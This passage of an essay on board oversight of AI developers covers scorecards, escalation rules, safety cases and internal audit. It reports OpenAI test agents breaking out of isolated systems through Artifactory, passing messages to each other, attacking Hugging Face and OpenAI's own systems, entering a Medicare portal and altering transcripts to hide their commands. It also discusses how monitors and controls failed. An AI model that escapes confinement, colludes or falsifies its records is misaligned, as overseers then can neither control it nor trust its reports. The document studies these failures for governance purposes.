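- Position: 0.6% of the team's own attempts got through, against a limit of 1%. Independent testers got through in 5% of theirs.
- Trend: the team's own figure was 0.2% two quarters ago and 0.4% last quarter, measured the same way.
- Uncertainty: the upper bound on the team's figure is 1.2%. Nobody has tried attacks in languages other than English.
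- Open breaches: the filter has been outside its limit since the independent result arrived 24 days ago. The head of safeguards has six more weeks to fix it.
- Dissent: the head of product thinks few real attackers would spend two months inventing new tricks. The head of testing disagrees and wants to wait.
- Decision sought: delay the release by six weeks, or go ahead with advanced biology questions blocked.

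Dissent is probably the item most easily left out of a board report, because the person writing the report often wants the board to approve something. Directors should receive dissent in the dissenter's own words. If several reports in a row contain no disagreement, directors should ask whether everyone really agreed.

Asking directors to choose between two options, each with its drawbacks, makes them responsible for the outcome. When they receive a paper "for information", they can read about a breach, feel concerned and move on to the next item.

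### How an average hides a breach

A scorecard puts several indicators next to their limits or targets. Suppose a developer scores five areas from 1 to 5, and a score below 3 means the area is outside its limit. Filters, cybersecurity and incident response each score 5, staff training scores 4, and monitoring of AI agents scores 1. The average is (5 + 5 + 5 + 4 + 1) / 5 = 4.0, which looks comfortable even though the developer barely monitors its agents.

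The table compares these scores with three other sets.

| Scores in the five areas | Average | Worst score | Areas outside their limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 4, 1 | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 1 | 4.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 5, 2, 2, 2 | 3.2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 0 |

If the company improves staff training from 4 to 5, its average rises to 4.2 while the monitoring stays as bad as before. The board could give monitoring more weight, but monitoring would need nearly half of the total before its failure pulled the overall score below 3. With training still at 4, the other four areas average 4.75, so if monitoring has a share w of the total weight, the overall score is 4.75 − 3.75w, which falls below 3 only when w is greater than about 0.47.

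Averaging also treats every point as equally important. Suppose each lost point multiplies the risk of a catastrophe by ten, from 0.001% a year at a score of 5 to 10% a year at a score of 1. The company in the first row then has a total risk of about 10% a year, and the one in the last row about 0.05%. The first company's risk is about 200 times as high, even though their average scores are the same.

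Some companies might prefer to report only the worst score so that a strong area can't hide a weak one, but that score doesn't show how many areas are outside their limits. Between the second and third rows, the worst score improves from 1 to 2 while the number of areas outside their limits rises from one to three. False alarms also become more frequent as the scorecard grows. With twenty areas, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in any quarter, the board would see at least one in 64% of quarters and might stop paying attention.

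It is better to give each area its own limit and begin the report by listing the areas that are outside their limits. This takes more space, and it doesn't show how the risks add up. Where the company can estimate risks as probabilities, it can report the total separately, next to the maximum the board approved.

### Red, amber and green

Many scorecards use colours instead of numbers. The filter's register entry set a warning level of 0.5% and a limit of 1%, so a natural scheme would show failure rates below 0.5% as green, from 0.5% to 1% as amber, and above 1% as red. The filter's failure rate could then almost double, from 0.51% to 0.99%, and still show as amber.

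The colour also depends on which figure staff use, and the directors don't see that choice. The team's result is amber at the observed rate of 0.6% but red at the upper bound of 1.2%. If the person responsible for the filter picks the colour, they have an obvious reason to prefer amber.

Green is often the most misleading colour on a scorecard because it can mean either that a safeguard passed a hard test or that nobody tested it. A fourth colour for "not tested" would separate the two cases. Areas tend to stay amber because the rating worries people without requiring them to do anything, so the board can ask how many months each area has been its current colour. It can also ask for the figure next to each colour, since colours help a busy reader find the right line but don't replace the numbers.

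### Commonwealth Bank's red reports

The inquiry into Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, shows what can happen when directors rely on summaries. APRA, the banking regulator, set it up in August 2017 after the country's financial-crime agency sued the bank over breaches of anti-money-laundering laws. Laker, Broadbent and Samuel (2018) examined the board's papers and minutes and interviewed directors and staff for *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia*.

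The bank's internal auditors gave their most serious rating, Red, to three reports on its defences against money laundering, in 2013, 2015 and 2016. The later reports repeated earlier findings, and in 2016 the auditors wrote that significant problems from both previous audits remained unaddressed. But members of the board's audit committee did not routinely receive Red reports, and hardly anyone except the chair asked for them. The members relied on a summary that the auditors prepared and presented together with the chair. The managers responsible for fixing the problems did not normally have to appear before the committee.

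The warning was also slow to reach the directors who oversaw risk. The audit committee discussed the second report in August 2015 without formally referring it to the risk committee. The board asked for the risk committee to receive an update later that year, but the risk committee's reports did not reflect how serious the matter was until November 2016. Members who sat only on the risk committee told the inquiry they could not remember receiving the Red reports.

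The bank's scorecard had the averaging problem too. Until 2017, the risk committee saw only totals for this kind of risk, such as the share of all controls that were untested or unsatisfactory. A total can stay within its limit while one crucial control fails. The bank later split the figures into seven themes, but Laker and colleagues warned that a spike in one important indicator could still go unnoticed within its theme, and that the reports showed no long-term trend. Other measures tracked whether staff had followed procedures, such as recording incidents within five business days, and were a poor guide to how much risk the bank was running.

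The inquiry found no systematic attempt to mislead the board, but it did find cases of "good news" messaging. One update to the audit committee on an outside review included essentially only the positive parts. Another update offered the risk committee reassurance that a process was largely working, based on a single example. The directors did not push back much, and people at the bank told the inquiry that the audit committee was "slick" and "world class".

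Laker and colleagues already knew which risk had turned into a scandal, so the warnings look more obvious than they probably were. Still, three Red reports on one subject would have stood out to anyone who read them. APRA added A$1 billion to the bank's minimum capital requirement, as Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank's Success 'Dulled Senses,' APRA Inquiry Finds* (2018) reported. The audit committee began to receive Red reports in full, along with significant Amber ones. Commonwealth Bank (2018) also promised better reporting of customer complaints, on which its board had received no figures.

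### What Anthropic reports

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required it to publish two kinds of document. A *Risk Report* estimates the risk from all the models the company has released and explains why it released them. A *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists detailed goals for its safety work. Risk Reports appear every three to six months, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

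Anthropic's Risk Reports normally don't need the board's approval. GovAI explains that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a report if Anthropic partly justifies going ahead by arguing that its model adds little to existing risk. This gives the trustees, who otherwise have no vote on individual models, a say in the cases where the company's reasoning is easiest to abuse. An independent outsider must review a report if Anthropic has significantly redacted it and it concerns a "highly capable" model, which is a very high threshold.

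In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. The company now also needs the trust's approval for the reviewers it chooses and must brief the trust regularly. The trustees can get a second opinion even when a report isn't heavily redacted. But the change doesn't specify what the briefings must contain, and trustees who hear only from executives would have the same difficulty as Commonwealth Bank's directors.

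The roadmap is less useful for judging the safety team. On April 2, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met two of the roadmap's goals by launching some ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. A director can easily confirm that both happened, but neither shows that the models became harder to misuse or steal. This is understandable a few weeks into a new plan, and Anthropic replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for them. The directors should expect later goals to include results.

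Anthropic's documents also include doubts that summaries tend to omit. In February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like", so it published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. A board paper that said only "threshold not crossed" would have been accurate, but it would have omitted this uncertainty, which the directors most needed to know about.

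### What OpenAI reports

The Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report described earlier go to the Safety Advisory Group. Directors on the Safety and Security Committee can oversee the resulting decision after reading both reports in full or after hearing a ten-minute summary of the group's recommendation.

OpenAI also produces reports to meet its legal duties in Europe. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes OpenAI's commitment to consider at least every six months whether to update these reports for its most capable models. The company must also revise them if further training changes a model's abilities or a new integration makes it riskier. That rule would also suit board papers, because a report can go out of date well before the next one is due. However, OpenAI says the process behind these reports covers internally used models only in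 some cases, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

The table separates what the public can read from what directors and trustees are known to receive.

| | Public | Known to reach directors or trustees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Reports, sometimes redacted; the roadmap | Regular briefings for the trust; Risk Reports that the board and trust must approve |
| OpenAI | Safety frameworks; reports on its models | For the safety committee's chair, the same information as the company's directors |

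The directors probably see much more than this. Zico Kolter testified that the committee's requests for more data had delayed models, so it doesn't simply accept what it first receives. But outsiders can't tell whether its papers give the uncertainty in each result or record disagreements among staff. When Christiano joined the committee, he wrote that the rest of the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This is good advice for the public, although the committee's own papers will mostly concern things that outsiders can't verify.

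### Safety cases

A *safety case* presents an argument instead of a set of measurements. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from industries where failures can kill people. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes applying it to a model's training, before there is anything to release.

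The author of a safety case starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. In an invented example for a training run, the main claim might be that the model will not cause serious harm outside the company's test systems. It could depend on three others:

1. The model cannot reach the internet from the systems it runs on.
2. If it finds a way out, monitors will notice within minutes.
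3. Staff can stop the run before the model does serious damage.

For the second claim, staff would have to show that the monitors catch most escape attempts and run on every system the model uses. A scorecard could have shown an excellent detection rate for OpenAI's monitors even while they were switched off for the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. In a careful safety case, the missing evidence of coverage would have been obvious.

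A safety case for training would also give directors something to examine before a dangerous run begins, when a veto over public release doesn't help. But the model changes as it trains, so an argument that was sound at the start may be wrong a month later. The case would need to specify which abilities would invalidate it, and staff would have to test the model for them during the run.

The main weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the project to go ahead. They may collect evidence for each claim without looking hard for evidence against it, and a long, orderly document can make a poor argument look thorough. Few directors could find the flaws themselves. A board that adopts safety cases should pay someone outside the project to write the best case against each one, and read the two together. It still needs ordinary scorecards to check whether the monitors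 are working in the months after a safety case is written.

### What OpenAI's board heard before November 2023

Better report formats are little help if directors can't trust the person who controls the information. In November 2023, four OpenAI directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One of the four, Helen Toner, later said he had withheld information from the board for years, misrepresented events and sometimes lied.

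Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that Sam Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" for them to know how well the processes worked. She also said the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* has the transcript.

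Bret Taylor, who became chair after the firing, replied that the company was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. He cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had found that the old board's decision was not based on concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to outsiders such as investors and customers. He added that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. In The Economist, Taylor and Larry Summers, another new director, wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern required replacing Altman, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*.

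The two accounts conflict less than they appear. Toner had written in 2023 that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors were not trying to slow its work (quoted in Fortune, 2023). A board can lose trust in its chief executive's reports without believing that any particular product is dangerous. Taylor's statement did not address Toner's claim about the safety processes. The review might have, but Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former director, said that OpenAI had not shared the review's report with employees, the press or the public.

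Later testimony supports part of Toner's account. In a recorded deposition played at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She had also voted to fire him, so she is not a neutral witness. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said in her own deposition that Altman had falsely told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review (Futurism's *Under Oath*). Her account does not show what he told the board.

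The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk's case was that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich themselves, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors received accurate information about safety. Toner's claim is credible but unproven. Even on a generous reading of Altman's conduct, the board had made itself far too dependent on him, since Toner called him its main source of information about the company.

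### Private sessions and raw results

An obvious remedy is for directors to meet the head of safety without other executives present. Toner said that in October 2023 two executives told directors about problems with Altman that they had not felt comfortable sharing before, and sent supporting screenshots and documents. If such a meeting happens every board cycle, nobody has to risk looking disloyal by asking for one. Directors could ask what the final paper left out, which test the head of safety trusts least, and which requests for staff or computing power executives refused.

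The head of safety may still keep quiet, since the chief executive probably decides their pay, or may exaggerate a danger to get a bigger budget, with nobody there to object. Directors should therefore ask for evidence and give executives a chance to answer. They should also talk to more junior staff, because a warning sent to executives reaches the board only if someone passes it on. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes two employees who warned top executives by email that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The warnings came months before those models attacked Hugging Face. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

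Commonwealth Bank's experience suggests that the whole committee should attend these sessions. The chair of its audit committee met the auditors before every meeting. Laker and colleagues praised his diligence, but the other members relied on him to tell them what mattered. On the risk committee, the chair and the chief risk officer worked so closely that others thought the real meeting had already happened.

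Directors could also ask an analyst who works for the committee to check board papers against the raw results. They don't have time to read thousands of test records themselves, and some would contain dangerous biological information that few people should see. The analyst would take a random sample of 20 lines from past board papers and trace each one back to the original test. If one line in ten had lost an important caveat, the analyst would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one of them. The analyst should pick the lines, because the safety team could choose the ones it summarised well.

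## What happens when a limit is breached

When an indicator passes its limit, someone has to decide whether to stop the work, repair the safeguard or carry on. A company should settle in advance who makes that decision and how fast, because during a breach the people on duty will have little information and executives may be reluctant to delay a launch.

### From detection to a decision

At the delivery firm, a breach of the inspection limit might go like this:

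1. Detection: on Monday a clerk finds that a van has gone 10,400 miles since its last brake inspection.
2. Notice: she tells the depot manager and the fleet-safety team the same day.
3. Containment: the team takes the van off the road before anyone knows whether its brakes are worn.
4. Decision: the firm repairs the van, retires it, or lets it run for two more weeks because parts are late.

If the depot manager has not booked an inspection by Wednesday, the problem goes automatically to the head of operations. This is *escalation*, passing a problem to a higher authority under a set rule and within a set time. Letting the van run is *risk acceptance*, a recorded decision, with a named owner and an end date, to continue despite a risk above its limit.

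How soon people need to hear about a breach depends on how quickly the harm can grow. Worn brakes may give the firm days. An AI agent that breaks out of its test system can do serious damage within hours, so containment can't wait for a meeting. An AI developer could divide the decisions like this:

| Decision | Who can take it | Who has to hear about it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a training run or switch off a feature | Safety staff on duty, without asking anyone | Executives, within an hour |
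| Repair the safeguard | The executive who owns the risk | The safety team, which tests it again |
| Restart after a pause | An executive who does not run the project, with written advice from the safety team | The board's committee, before the restart if the breach was severe |
| Accept a breach for up to 60 days, within the board's total | The chief executive | The board's committee, within a day |
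| Extend an acceptance, or exceed the board's total | The board | The safety team, in writing |

Safety staff can pause work without approval because a pause is usually easy to reverse. If they needed permission, work would continue whenever nobody senior was available. A nervous employee could halt an expensive training run unnecessarily, but executives can deal with this by reviewing pauses afterwards. Safety staff shouldn't be able to accept a risk, since that means weighing safety against the company's other aims, and they would then have to judge their own decision.

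Even a short acceptance can use up a lot of the board's appetite. In the earlier worked example, the filter's 5% failure rate meant a yearly risk of 0.2%, against the 0.04% the board had allowed for biological misuse. Suppose the company has already released the model, and the chief executive accepts the breach for 60 days while engineers repair the filter. The risk over that period is

0.2% × 60 / 365 ≈ 0.033%,

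which is more than four-fifths of the allowance for the whole year. Two extensions of 60 days would bring the risk to about 0.1%, all that the board tolerates in a year from every cause combined. Each request would look modest by itself. An application for an extension should therefore give the total number of days the breach has lasted, and go to someone more senior than the person who approved the original period.

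### Seven Australian companies outside their appetites

Boards often let breaches run much longer than 60 days. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's companies regulator, examined this after a public inquiry into misconduct in banking and insurance. Its *Director and officer oversight of non‑financial risk report* (2019) covers seven large financial companies: AMP, ANZ, Commonwealth Bank, Insurance Australia Group, IOOF, National Australia Bank and Westpac. ASIC obtained more than 29,000 documents and conducted 60 interviews with directors and executives, focusing on compliance risk, the danger of penalties or losses from breaking laws and rules.

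It found that managers had operated outside the appetites their boards had approved for months or years at a time. At one company, all three financial risks stayed within appetite for 24 months, while two of the three non-financial risks were outside it throughout and the third was close to its limit. At another, one non-financial risk stayed outside appetite for 30 months. In September 2018, 62% of that company's non-financial measures were outside appetite or approaching it, compared with 6% of its financial ones.

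These managers could evidently keep to a limit when the risk was financial. Financial limits may be easier to keep partly because a bank can often reduce a financial risk by selling something, whereas fixing a compliance problem can mean rebuilding systems and hiring scarce specialists. Several companies told ASIC that their main obstacle was finding the right expertise. Some limits were also unrealistic. Boards had declared that the company complied with all laws, which a bank with millions of customers is unlikely to achieve. A long breach could therefore reflect a badly chosen limit as well as weak management.

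ASIC deliberately chose large companies and examined them just after a scandal, so its findings don't show how common the problem is elsewhere. It also relied partly on board minutes, which it acknowledged are not the only evidence of what directors do. But the companies recorded the breaches in their own measurements, and many conceded they had been outside their risk appetite for a long time.

ASIC described the boards' attitude as tacit acceptance. Staff learn how much risk a company really tolerates from what happens after a breach. A product manager who sees a filter with a 5% failure rate stay on the market for six months will reasonably assume 5% is acceptable when she plans her next launch. Engineers who want time to improve the filter will lose the argument to engineers with a deadline. The board's written limit is still 1%, but the company's actual appetite is now 5%, and nobody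 has had to justify the change or take responsibility for it. ASIC pointed out that a stated appetite the company never meets can also mislead employees and regulators who rely on it.

It wanted boards to challenge the repair schedule, ask for the underlying cause of repeated breaches and consider whether managers need to stop the activity, not just express disappointment. One company said it would change how it provided certain products if it expected to be outside its risk appetite for long. Directors can also review the appetite openly. For the filter, they would have to approve a risk larger than their tolerance for all dangers combined, which they would probably refuse to do if someone put it to them that way.

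If every breach had to stop the business, managers would press for looser limits or fewer measurements. Allowing breaches to be accepted temporarily reduces that pressure, provided that the acceptances actually end.

Informal escalation makes a tolerated breach harder to notice. ASIC found that serious problems often reached directors through unstructured contact between committee meetings. This may be quick, but only some directors hear about the problem, and there may be no record of what anyone decided.

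### OpenAI's incidents, month by month

OpenAI had several chances in 2026 to stop its agents before they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report on the events on August 26 and summarised it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside investigation the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

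OpenAI ran many of its tests on isolated computers without internet access. The agents could install software from an internal store called Artifactory, and they exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. They also used it to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team noticed forbidden internet access and messages around this time |
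| June 18 | Agents entered a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme | OpenAI learned of this in August |
| June 27 | A security alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | Staff found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory | They took it offline and rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
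| July 8–13 | Agents got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not yet know |
| July 19–21 | A new alert revealed agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests, connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20 and disclosed this the next day |
| July 25 | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible |
| August | | It paused some training for two weeks, and restarted its largest run on August 28 |
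| September 10 | | It reported the Medicare entry to the government |
| September 20 | An agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot | OpenAI stopped that run and later announced a wider pause |
| September 28 | | The press reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |

On June 27, the on-call staff knew that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. But when Artifactory broke down a week later, the leaders handling the incident did not know how significant the messages were, even though a team had first seen them about 40 days earlier. The leaders blocked the flaws they had found and removed the login details that agents had been sharing. The tests restarted within two days, and the agents had internet access again a day later.

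The June decision looks worse in hindsight than it probably did at the time. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, so suspicious network activity would not have seemed unusual. That is a good reason to write down the triggers in advance, so an on-call engineer doesn't have to guess whether a model's hacking is part of the test.

OpenAI said it was developing such triggers, with a set response for each level of severity. It also promised to clarify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, uncertainty had instead led to the test continuing.

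On July 19, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from one of OpenAI's systems. They also broke out of their container and took over the machine it ran on. A pause half an hour after the alert, at 12:33, would have come before both events if staff had classed the alert as severe and the pause had reached every agent involved.

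OpenAI also estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may overstate how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had improved their ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the attack. It doesn't show how soon they would detect other kinds of behaviour.

### What the outside investigation covered

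Wijk and colleagues confirmed that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents had also altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined to make it look as though they had run different commands. The alterations were small, but responders should still keep a separate record of what agents do.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They covered events from June 26 onward, but not OpenAI's response or its planned repairs. CrowdStrike, a security company hired to assist with the response, helped validate key findings. The public still depends largely on OpenAI's own account of the May warning, the June decision and the July restart. A board that commissions such an investigation should include managers' decisions in its scope, since the agents' behaviour explains only part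 of what went wrong.

Some outsiders heard much sooner than others. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the same day it found the connection, but the government heard about the Medicare entry 84 days after it happened and at least ten days after OpenAI learned of it. The company may have needed time to confirm what its agents had done, because it was then reviewing months of their activity. A rule could still require a preliminary warning within a day or two and the details later.

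### The pauses and the board committee

A pause keeps a problem from getting worse, and the decision to end the pause shows how much of the remaining risk the company accepts. In August, OpenAI said it was using the pause to strengthen its systems and moving staff to safety work, even though this significantly set back its research. In September it went further, saying it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Confidence is a weak condition for a restart because the people who feel it may also want to resume. The board could ask that the safeguards pass a test first.

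Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. Giving up a release is expensive, so this is fairly strong evidence that test results can change what the company does. It would be more useful to know whether the model breached a limit set before the tests.

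Little is known about the role of the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. OpenAI said in its technical report that the investigation and repairs were "subject to review through OpenAI's established safety governance processes", and described the committee's oversight in general terms. It said that response teams reported regularly to executives, but did not say when the committee first heard about the attack, whether the committee asked for any of the pauses, or whether it approved the restart on August 28. The committee's role in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is also unclear. Christiano wrote on joining the committee that he was encouraged by how seriously its other members took the danger of losing control of AI, but he was giving his impression as a new member.

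The committee may have done a lot in private. For each pause, the committee's minutes should show who proposed it, what evidence the directors saw, and what conditions had to be met before work could resume.

### Pay, removal and named executives

A board can also remove the people responsible for a breach or cut their pay, but those same people often decide whether to tell the board about it.

Suppose a manager discovers a breach in her area. If she reports it, she loses $50,000 of her bonus. If she hides it and someone finds out, she loses $150,000, but she thinks the chance of that is only 20%. Hiding the breach would then cost her $30,000 on average, so she has a financial incentive to keep quiet. To make reporting the cheaper choice, the company could raise the penalty for hiding above $250,000, raise the chance of discovery above one in three, or cut the cost of reporting below $30,000.

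Making it less damaging for managers to report a breach is usually easiest. The board could base their annual bonus on how quickly they report breaches and how long the repairs take, and reserve the large penalty for concealment. Reporting shouldn't spare managers all consequences, however. If a manager neglected a safeguard for a year, the company can still penalise the neglect. It can also hold back part of the bonus for several years, since some failures come to light long after the bonus is awarded.

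Removing someone is a stronger measure, but it requires knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's technical report attributes the June 27 decision only to on-call staff. That is sensible in a public document, because naming a junior employee would discourage others from being candid. Inside the company, the board needs to know which executive was in charge of the system that left the decision to whoever was on call.

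Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, is designed to establish in advance who is responsible for a breach. Regulators approve the people who hold the most senior jobs, and a written statement sets out each person's responsibilities. If a bank breaks a rule in an executive's area, regulators can fine the executive, but only if they can show that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent or end the breach. An AI developer could write such statements without waiting for a law. One executive might be responsible for keeping agents isolated during tests, and another for deciding when a paused test may restart.

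Naming an executive as responsible makes it harder for everyone to assume that a colleague is dealing with a problem. It also gives that executive a personal reason to keep bad news quiet, or to spend time collecting documents to prove they took reasonable steps. The regime therefore needs to protect people who report on their superiors. In 2018, British regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 over his attempts to identify the author of an anonymous letter that raised concerns about a senior recruit. Barclays also cut his bonus by £500,000.

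### The dismissals at OpenAI

How a company treats people who bring bad news became an urgent question at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, when it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. About a week later, on October 8, the three published an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other groups. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and urged OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

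The two sides disagree about the reasons for the firings. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said her dismissal concerned an executive's email.

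OpenAI said all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns. It described a significant breach of trust "beyond what’s outlined in the letter" in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). It also told NPR that each had violated policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It has not published its evidence.

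*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking information about the internal designs of its models. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their chats with an outside researcher to disappear. People use this setting for ordinary privacy as well as for concealment, and it deletes messages that might have cleared the researchers.

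A company may reasonably punish someone for leaking its designs. Even Anthropic's agreement to give METR staff "employee-like access" excludes model architectures. But Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along, and that they had followed the rules in place at the time. A board committee could check much of this account by asking for the policies, their dates and the evidence against each person.

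### An error and its disclosure

Suppose an engineer accidentally leaves a monitor switched off over a weekend. The company may respond to the error by retraining her, or by disciplining her if she was reckless. But if she reports the mistake on Monday and ends up worse off than a colleague who hid the same one, the company has penalized her for reporting it, and everyone who hears about it has a reason to stay silent next time.

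Wang said OpenAI had given her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. She said that when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes. If that was all she did, OpenAI fired someone who had promptly disclosed a small mistake. If she repeatedly broke the rules in other ways, as the company implies, her disclosure may have had nothing to do with the firing. OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith, and its directors could test that by comparing her case with those of other employees who opened something they shouldn't have.

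The committee could make the same comparison for the other two by asking whether OpenAI had fired anyone who had similar contacts outside the company but had not criticised its safety work. Someone independent of the executives the researchers had criticised should make the comparison. OpenAI's statement mentions an internal investigation but not the committee.

Even if OpenAI was right, the dismissals may discourage others from speaking up, as thezvi expects in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Most employees can't see the evidence, but they know that three outspoken colleagues lost their jobs at once and say they never received a written explanation. OpenAI's research leaders replied that they agreed with the letter's recommendations, but a frightened employee is likely to pay more attention to what happens to the next critic.

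A company can promise that reporting a problem will never itself count against anyone, and put the reasons for any dismissal in writing. It can't give employees who raise concerns immunity for everything else, because someone about to be caught leaking could then raise a concern to protect themselves. It could also require the board's safety committee to approve the dismissal of any safety employee who has raised a concern in the past year. If the company fears an immediate leak, it can cut off the person's access that day and let the committee decide whether to dismiss them.

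## How internal audit tests a safety team

A board committee that wants to trace a scorecard back to the original tests, or compare one dismissal with others, needs people who don't work for the executives it is checking. Internal auditors do this kind of work in most large companies, and at an AI developer they could tell the directors how far to trust the safety team's reports.

### What auditors check that testers do not

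Schuett points out that people use "internal audit" in two senses. Loosely, it means any check by a company's own staff, including tests of a model. In corporate governance, it means the third line, the unit that reports to the board independently of management.

In the earlier filter example, the safety team reports that 0.6% of its attempts got past the filter, and independent testers report 5%. Both figures measure how well the filter works, whereas an internal auditor would investigate how the company arrived at 0.6%, including who chose the attacks and how many rounds the team ran before the one it reported. The auditor would also check whether anyone had to act on the 5%. Schuett describes a chief risk officer who tells the board how large a risk is and a chief auditor who tells it how much to trust that report.

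Auditors also don't build safeguards, set limits or approve releases. If they did, they would later have to judge their own work.

### From a list of risks to a checked repair

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, adapt the standard audit cycle to AI developers. It has roughly six steps:

1. Auditors list what they could examine. They trace how a danger such as a major cyberattack could come about, and note each point where something should stop it: the tests for hacking ability, the filters, the monitoring after release, the incident response and the release decision itself.
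2. They rank these by how much risk remains after the safeguards.
3. The chief auditor proposes a plan for the coming year, and the board or one of its committees approves it.
4. Auditors gather evidence through interviews, documents and tests of their own.
5. They report each finding to managers and the board, with a rating, a recommendation, the managers' response, an owner and a due date.
6. They check that the repair works.

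The sample plan from Gomez and colleagues allows 100 days for auditing the tests of the model's hacking ability, 100 for the filters and 80 for incident response. Together, these audits would take one person more than a year, and they don't check whether a thief could copy the model.

When gathering evidence, auditors assess a control's design separately from its operation. At the delivery firm, they would first ask whether an inspection every 10,000 miles is frequent enough to catch worn brakes, and then whether the depots did the inspections. A safety framework can likewise fail because staff ignore a good rule or because the rule they follow is useless.

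Auditors who see enough evidence can give "reasonable assurance" that a control works. If the company restricts what they see, they can give only "limited assurance". A director who receives limited assurance should find out what the auditors couldn't examine and who denied them access.

The last step, checking that problems have been fixed, is easy to neglect. Commonwealth Bank's auditors reported weak defences against money laundering three times in four years. A finding should stay open until the auditors have tested the fix themselves, and the board should see a list of overdue findings.

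### Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the chief auditor

The dismissals at OpenAI show why the IIA wants the board, not executives, to hire and fire the chief auditor. Executives with that power could dismiss the chief auditor after an unwelcome finding and give a reason that nobody outside the company can check.

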